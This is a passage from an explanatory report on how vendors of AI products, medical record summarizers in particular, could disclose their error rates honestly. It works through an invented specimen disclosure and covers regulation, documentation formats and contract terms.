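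The political background makes this objection more serious. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the FTC to issue a policy statement explaining when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to an AI model's truthful outputs. His order cited a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination as one that might force models to produce false results. But whether a result is false can depend on what the model is supposed to predict. A hiring model might accurately predict whom a company would have hired in the past and still be wrong about who would do the job well. A change that makes it less accurate about past hiring could make it more accurate about job performance.

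Safety measures raise a similar problem. A vendor may program a medical chatbot to decline questions about doses, which prevents some dangerous errors but also withholds some correct answers. The vendor would be wise to disclose this restriction to avoid a dispute over whether it is suppressing accurate information.

The FTC accepted comments until July 31, and the docket listed 40 of them in late July. The Federal Register still listed the policy statement as a proposal at the end of August. Even a final statement would not be a binding regulation. It would describe how the FTC intends to apply Section 5, and the agency would still have to prove deception in each case.

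## What an honest reliability disclosure would contain

No government provides a standard form for reporting how often a product is wrong, so a vendor that wants to report this honestly has to design its own. A good disclosure describes what the vendor tested and what it found, and is short enough for a busy buyer to read.

### A specimen disclosure

Wrenfield Summary is an invented product, and every figure in this disclosure is made up.

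| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Product and date | Wrenfield Summary 2.3, released July 20, 2026. We last updated this page on November 30, 2026. |
| Intended use | Summarizing the English-language records of adult hospital patients for a doctor who is taking over their care. Do not use it for children or as the only source for a prescription. |
| What counts as an error | An unsupported statement is one that the record contradicts or does not contain, such as "history of stroke" when no entry mentions a stroke. An omission is a missing allergy, current medicine, active diagnosis or pending test. Either is serious if it could change the patient's treatment. We do not count mistakes that were already in the record. |
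| Sample | We drew 1,250 requests at random, one per patient, from those that six hospitals made in May 2026, and ran version 2.3 on them in June. Five other customers did not let us use their records. |
| Abstentions | The product declined 50 requests (4.0 percent), mostly because it could not read scanned pages. It wrote summaries for the other 1,200. |
| Graders | Two physicians from outside the company independently checked every summary against the full record. Both found a serious error in 24 summaries, and only one of them did in another 42 (a kappa of 0.52). A third physician reviewed those 42 and upheld 9, for a total of 33. |
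| Known weak areas | Intensive care and handwritten notes. In 21 of the 33 summaries, the only serious errors concerned medicines or allergies, so check those against the chart. |
| Monitoring since release | From August to October, physicians checked 150 randomly chosen summaries a month and found serious errors in 14 of 450 (3.1 percent; 95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 5.2). Customers reported 11 errors. We investigate these reports but do not use them to estimate the error rate. |
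| What triggers a retest | A change to the model, its instructions or its search; a new type of ward; or a month in which physicians find serious errors in 10 or more of the 150 summaries. |

The June results, with 95 percent confidence intervals, are:

| Ward | Summaries | With an unsupported statement | With an omission | With a serious error of either kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine | 640 | 3.1% (2.0–4.8) | 5.9% (4.4–8.0) | 1.9% (1.1–3.2) |
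| Surgery | 400 | 3.5% (2.1–5.8) | 7.0% (4.9–9.9) | 2.0% (1.0–3.9) |
| Intensive care | 160 | 8.8% (5.3–14.2) | 17.5% (12.4–24.1) | 8.1% (4.8–13.4) |
| All | 1,200 | 4.0% (3.0–5.3) | 7.8% (6.4–9.5) | 2.8% (2.0–3.8) |

The overall rate of serious errors is 2.8 percent, but an intensive care unit should expect something closer to 8 percent.

The confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty from the graders' disagreements. The rate would be 2.0 percent if only errors found by both physicians counted, and 5.5 percent if errors found by either one counted. The kappa of 0.52 indicates only moderate agreement. Wrenfield could truthfully say that its graders agreed on 96.5 percent of summaries, but that figure is high mainly because serious errors are rare.

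If the product also had a filter for errors, the disclosure should give the filter's sensitivity and specificity.

### Three claims rewritten

Suppose Wrenfield had also run its previous version, 2.2, on the same records, and its marketing department proposed these three claims:

| Proposed claim | What is wrong with it | Defensible version |
|---|---|---|
| "Hallucination-free summaries" | 48 of the 1,200 summaries contained an unsupported statement. | "In our June 2026 test, 4 percent of summaries contained a statement that the patient's record did not support." |
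| "99.9 percent accurate" | Only 55 of about 48,000 statements were unsupported, but the figure ignores omissions, and doctors rely on whole summaries. | "In our June 2026 test, about 1 summary in 36 contained an error or omission that could have changed the patient's treatment." |
| "Version 2.3 cuts hallucinations by 40 percent" | Unsupported statements became less common, but omissions became more common. | "On the same 1,200 records, summaries with an unsupported statement fell from 80 to 48, while summaries with an omission rose from 71 to 94." |

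Each version should link to the full disclosure. Pieces, under its agreement with Texas, must likewise define any metric it advertises.

A vendor that claims an improvement should also check that its test made the intended comparison. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) withdrew a claim that one setup "reduces hallucinations". The benchmark had measured how often the models' reports disagreed with existing labels, and nobody had checked the images to confirm that the disagreements were hallucinations. For Claude, the software had also sent the same prompt under both setups' names, so it compared one setup with itself.

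### Matching the wording to the evidence

| Evidence | Strongest sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| Benchmark score for the model alone | "The model we use answered 870 of this benchmark's 1,000 questions correctly. We have not tested our product on it." |
| Detector with no human check | "Our filter flagged 5 percent of summaries." |
| Random sample graded by experts | "Physicians found a serious error in 2.8 percent of 1,200 randomly chosen summaries (95 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 3.8)." |
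| Random sample with no errors | "Physicians found no invented diagnoses in 600 randomly chosen summaries, so we are 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.5 percent." |
| Simulated consultations | "In 30 scripted consultations, our scribe recorded the wrong drug twice." |
| Outside test on hard questions | "University researchers found errors in 17 percent of our answers to deliberately difficult questions." |
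| Records of edits | "Doctors signed two thirds of our notes without changing them." |
| Incident log | "Customers reported 11 errors from August to October." |
| Place on a government's approved list | "The province has approved us to sell to its doctors." |

Flags, edits, customer reports and government approval do not establish an error rate, so a vendor should keep them out of any passage about accuracy.

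Sometimes two kinds of evidence conflict. Suppose the model inside Wrenfield Summary scores 96 percent on a medical exam, but the monthly audits find serious errors in 27 of 450 summaries. That is 6.0 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.2 to 8.6, or about twice the rate in the June test. Wrenfield should lead with the audit because it measured the current product on customers' own patients:

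"Since August, physicians have found serious errors in 6.0 percent of our summaries, up from 2.8 percent in our test before release. We do not yet know why. We suggest planning on the higher figure. The underlying model scores 96 percent on a medical exam, but the exam does not involve summarizing records."

Wrenfield should not combine the two samples. That would give 60 errors in 1,650 summaries, or 3.6 percent, which would make the current product look better than the audits suggest.

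A vendor whose results conflict with an outsider's can regrade its own sample using the outsider's definition of an error. Thomson Reuters reported accuracy of about 90 percent for a product that Stanford had scored at 42 percent. If the company had graded the product's answers to customers' questions by Stanford's definition, lawyers could have seen how much of the gap came from the different definitions and how much from the different questions.

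### What existing formats ask about errors

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. All but two had a model card, and 75 percent included some safety information. But the safety sections often relied on general disclaimers, such as "may generate harmful content", without explaining how the developer had tested the model or when it failed. More popular models did not have more thorough cards.

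A system card is supposed to cover the whole system, but according to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), most focus on the model and leave out the other components. The cards also use different sections and metrics, which makes vendors hard to compare.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals and technology companies, has a card for AI products used in health care. In its draft, CHAI (2024) asks for the version of the underlying model, known risks, cautioned uses and plans for monitoring. For safety and reliability, it asks for a metric, the result and its interpretation, a description of the test data, and whether those data came from the same population as the training data. This is much closer to what a hospital needs. But the card has no separate fields for the definition of an error, agreement between graders, omissions or a confidence interval, so a vendor could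 still enter "98 percent accurate" as its result without giving any of these details.

CHAI's newer guidance for AI scribes, *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, is more specific. One of its measures is the share of notes with at least one clinically significant error. The framework says this measure has no validated universal threshold, and tells hospitals to set their own limit in advance and decide what to do if a product exceeds it. A hospital could ask vendors to report this measure on their cards.

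An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets its requirements. Companies in fields such as nuclear power and car manufacturing use them to show regulators that they comply with safety standards. For Wrenfield, the main claim might be that doctors can safely use the summaries in general medicine. Supporting it would require three further claims:

- serious errors are rare, supported by the June test;
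- doctors catch most of the errors that remain;
- Wrenfield will notice if the product gets worse, supported by the monthly audits.

Writing the argument out shows that Wrenfield has no evidence for the claim about doctors, which a disclosure that only listed test results could hide. It can also take a lot of work. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that assurance cases can run to several hundred pages and that people still do most of the reviewing. A one-page version would probably be enough for most summarizing products.

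### How complete the documents are

Studies of AI documentation have found large gaps, especially on factual errors. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the public documentation of 50 models on a 100-point scale, with 4 points for information about hallucinations. Across all 50 models, the documentation lost 124 of the 200 points available in that category, or 62 percent. Three language models assigned the scores by majority vote, based on how detailed the information was, not whether it was true.

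*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 102,000 published test results. For 96.5 percent of them, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold in 52 percent of cases. Buyers should therefore be wary of a score that only the vendor has published.

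The closest study to a survey of finished products covers veterinary software. *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure* (Brundage, 2026) checked the public documentation of 71 products against a list of 25 items. Brundage gave no credit for a percentage without a sample size, confidence interval or supporting study. Forty-five of the vendors disclosed none of the items. Brundage found public evidence of validation for 7 of 19 imaging products but only 1 of 47 scribes and other generative products. Vendors may share more with customers who ask, and Brundage did the scoring alone. Veterinary AI needs no federal approval before sale in North America, so the results may not apply to human medicine.

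### Putting the figures into a contract

A contract can supplement a disclosure of past performance by setting out what happens if the product gets worse. Many vendors promise nothing about accuracy in their standard terms. In a typical clause quoted in ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses*, the vendor gives no warranty of accuracy and the customer agrees to "independently verify all outputs." But Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026) reports that more deals now include accuracy thresholds and a duty to fix the product when it falls short. The insurance broker EPIC Brokers (2026) advises buyers to negotiate measurable accuracy targets, since a promise of zero errors is probably unrealistic.

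An accuracy warranty gives the buyer a remedy if the product does not perform as promised (Business Law Today, 2024). Its terms must allow for chance. Suppose Wrenfield promises a serious error rate of no more than 3 percent, and a hospital checks 400 random summaries each quarter. A product with a true rate of exactly 3 percent would produce more than 12 errors in about 42 percent of quarters, so a penalty that started at 13 errors would often punish a vendor that had kept its promise. If the penalty started at 19 errors, that vendor would be penalized in only about 4 percent of quarters, while a vendor whose product had a true rate of 6 percent would be penalized in about 88 percent.

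The buyer also needs the right to test. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a working document for public bodies, has the supplier test the system before delivery against metrics and thresholds agreed in advance. If asked, the supplier must run the tests in the buyer's environment. The clauses define the system's intended purpose partly by the supplier's sales materials, so a supplier could not easily advertise one use and test another. But the parties have to write the accuracy levels into an annex themselves. Sanchez-Graells criticized an earlier version for leaving that annex blank in *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, and he found little change in the update in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*. A hospital could fill the annex with Wrenfield's definitions and results. It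 should also secure the right to share its findings, which would help smaller hospitals that can't afford a test.

A warranty based on version 2.3 is worth little if the vendor can replace the model without warning. TianPan.co's *AI Procurement Clauses Lawyers Haven't Learned to Ask For* (2026) recommends "pinning", in which the contract names the exact model version and requires the vendor to keep it available for a set period and give notice before changing it. The blog cites a GSA draft that gave agencies access to a new version alongside the old one for 30 days after a major change and 15 after a minor one. A hospital could check 400 summaries in that time, which would take about 67 hours at ten minutes each. People should do at least some of the checking. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that automated similarity scores showed differences between models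 up to 28 times smaller than those human graders saw.

If the product misses its target, the contract might require the vendor to fix it, refund part of the fee or let the buyer leave. HFS Research suggests letting the buyer cancel without penalty on 30 days' notice. Vendors can reasonably ask for a chance to fix the problem first. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes such a compromise in GSA's June draft. A contractor would owe the cost of removing its system only if it failed to fix a problem after written notice and the government ended the contract for that reason. A hospital's contract should also let it switch the product off immediately if errors endanger patients, because a refund or notice period wouldn't protect them quickly enough.

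### When a warning helps

A warning to verify all outputs can inform buyers or contradict what the vendor has told them. One test is whether a customer who followed the warning would still get the advertised benefit. Suppose Wrenfield advertises that its summaries save doctors ten minutes per patient. If checking a summary against the full record takes twelve minutes, a doctor who follows the warning loses two minutes. The warning also contradicts a promise of "hallucination-free" summaries, because doctors would have no reason to look for errors the product never makes.

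Li, Yi and Chen argue in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) that brief disclaimers such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" work more as "liability shields" than as help for users. A more useful warning would tell users which errors to look for and how common they are. Wrenfield's advice to check medicines and allergies does this. If doctors followed it and caught every serious error of those kinds, 12 of the 33 affected summaries would still contain one, and the share of summaries with a serious error would fall from 2.8 to 1.0 percent. Checking two items is also far quicker than rereading the whole record.

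### Objections to publishing error rates

Publishing error rates may encourage vendors to manipulate them. Wrenfield could lower its rate by declining difficult records, leaving out intensive care or calling fewer errors serious. The specimen therefore reports abstentions, omissions and each type of ward separately. Vendors should also set their definitions before grading and have someone outside the company draw the sample. These steps make cheating harder but don't rule it out, so buyers still need to run their own tests.

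A vendor that publishes a 2.8 percent rate of serious errors may also look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores AI companies on how much they disclose, gives some support to this concern. Five of the largest companies, including OpenAI and Google, scored in the middle, and the index suggests that they want to avoid a low score but have little incentive to stand out. However, the three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to businesses, and they may disclose more because business customers ask for more information.

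Buyers can remove much of the disadvantage by requiring every bidder to complete the same disclosure and treating a blank field as a reason for concern. Disclosure may also speed up sales. CHAI's *How Transparency Can Accelerate Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that 15 health systems took two weeks to two months to review a single product, with much of that time spent on missing documents and repeated questions to vendors. The scribe company Nabla told CHAI that it already had much of the information its model card required. But CHAI promotes these cards, and its article gives no figures on whether they helped Nabla win customers.

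A vendor can publish its definitions, counts and confidence intervals without releasing confidential patient records, and an outside auditor can check those records under a confidentiality agreement. The vendor should combine very small groups, since a result for three patients on a named ward could identify someone. Trade secrets can stay private too, as in GSA's June draft, which exempted source code and model weights.

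Li and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection, that accuracy is too narrow a goal. They describe an "accuracy paradox" in which users trust a more accurate product more and check it less. Suppose 4 percent of a product's summaries contain a serious error and doctors catch three quarters of them. Errors then remain in 1 percent of summaries. If an upgrade halves the error rate to 2 percent, but doctors become complacent and catch only a quarter, errors remain in 1.5 percent, so the more accurate product puts more patients at risk.

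They also point out that a response can mislead without containing a false statement. A summary might describe a patient's minor complaints at length and mention a suspected cancer only in the last line. This summary would contain no error under Wrenfield's definitions.

*Beyond Accuracy* is mostly a conceptual argument and does not measure how often the paradox occurs. It still calls for developers to improve accuracy, but also for products to express uncertainty and let users trace an answer's reasoning. Wrenfield could link each statement to the entry that supports it and ask its graders whether each summary gives the right emphasis. It could also audit the summaries after doctors have reviewed them and publish that error rate beside the rate for the drafts. Hospitals would then know if doctors were catching fewer errors.
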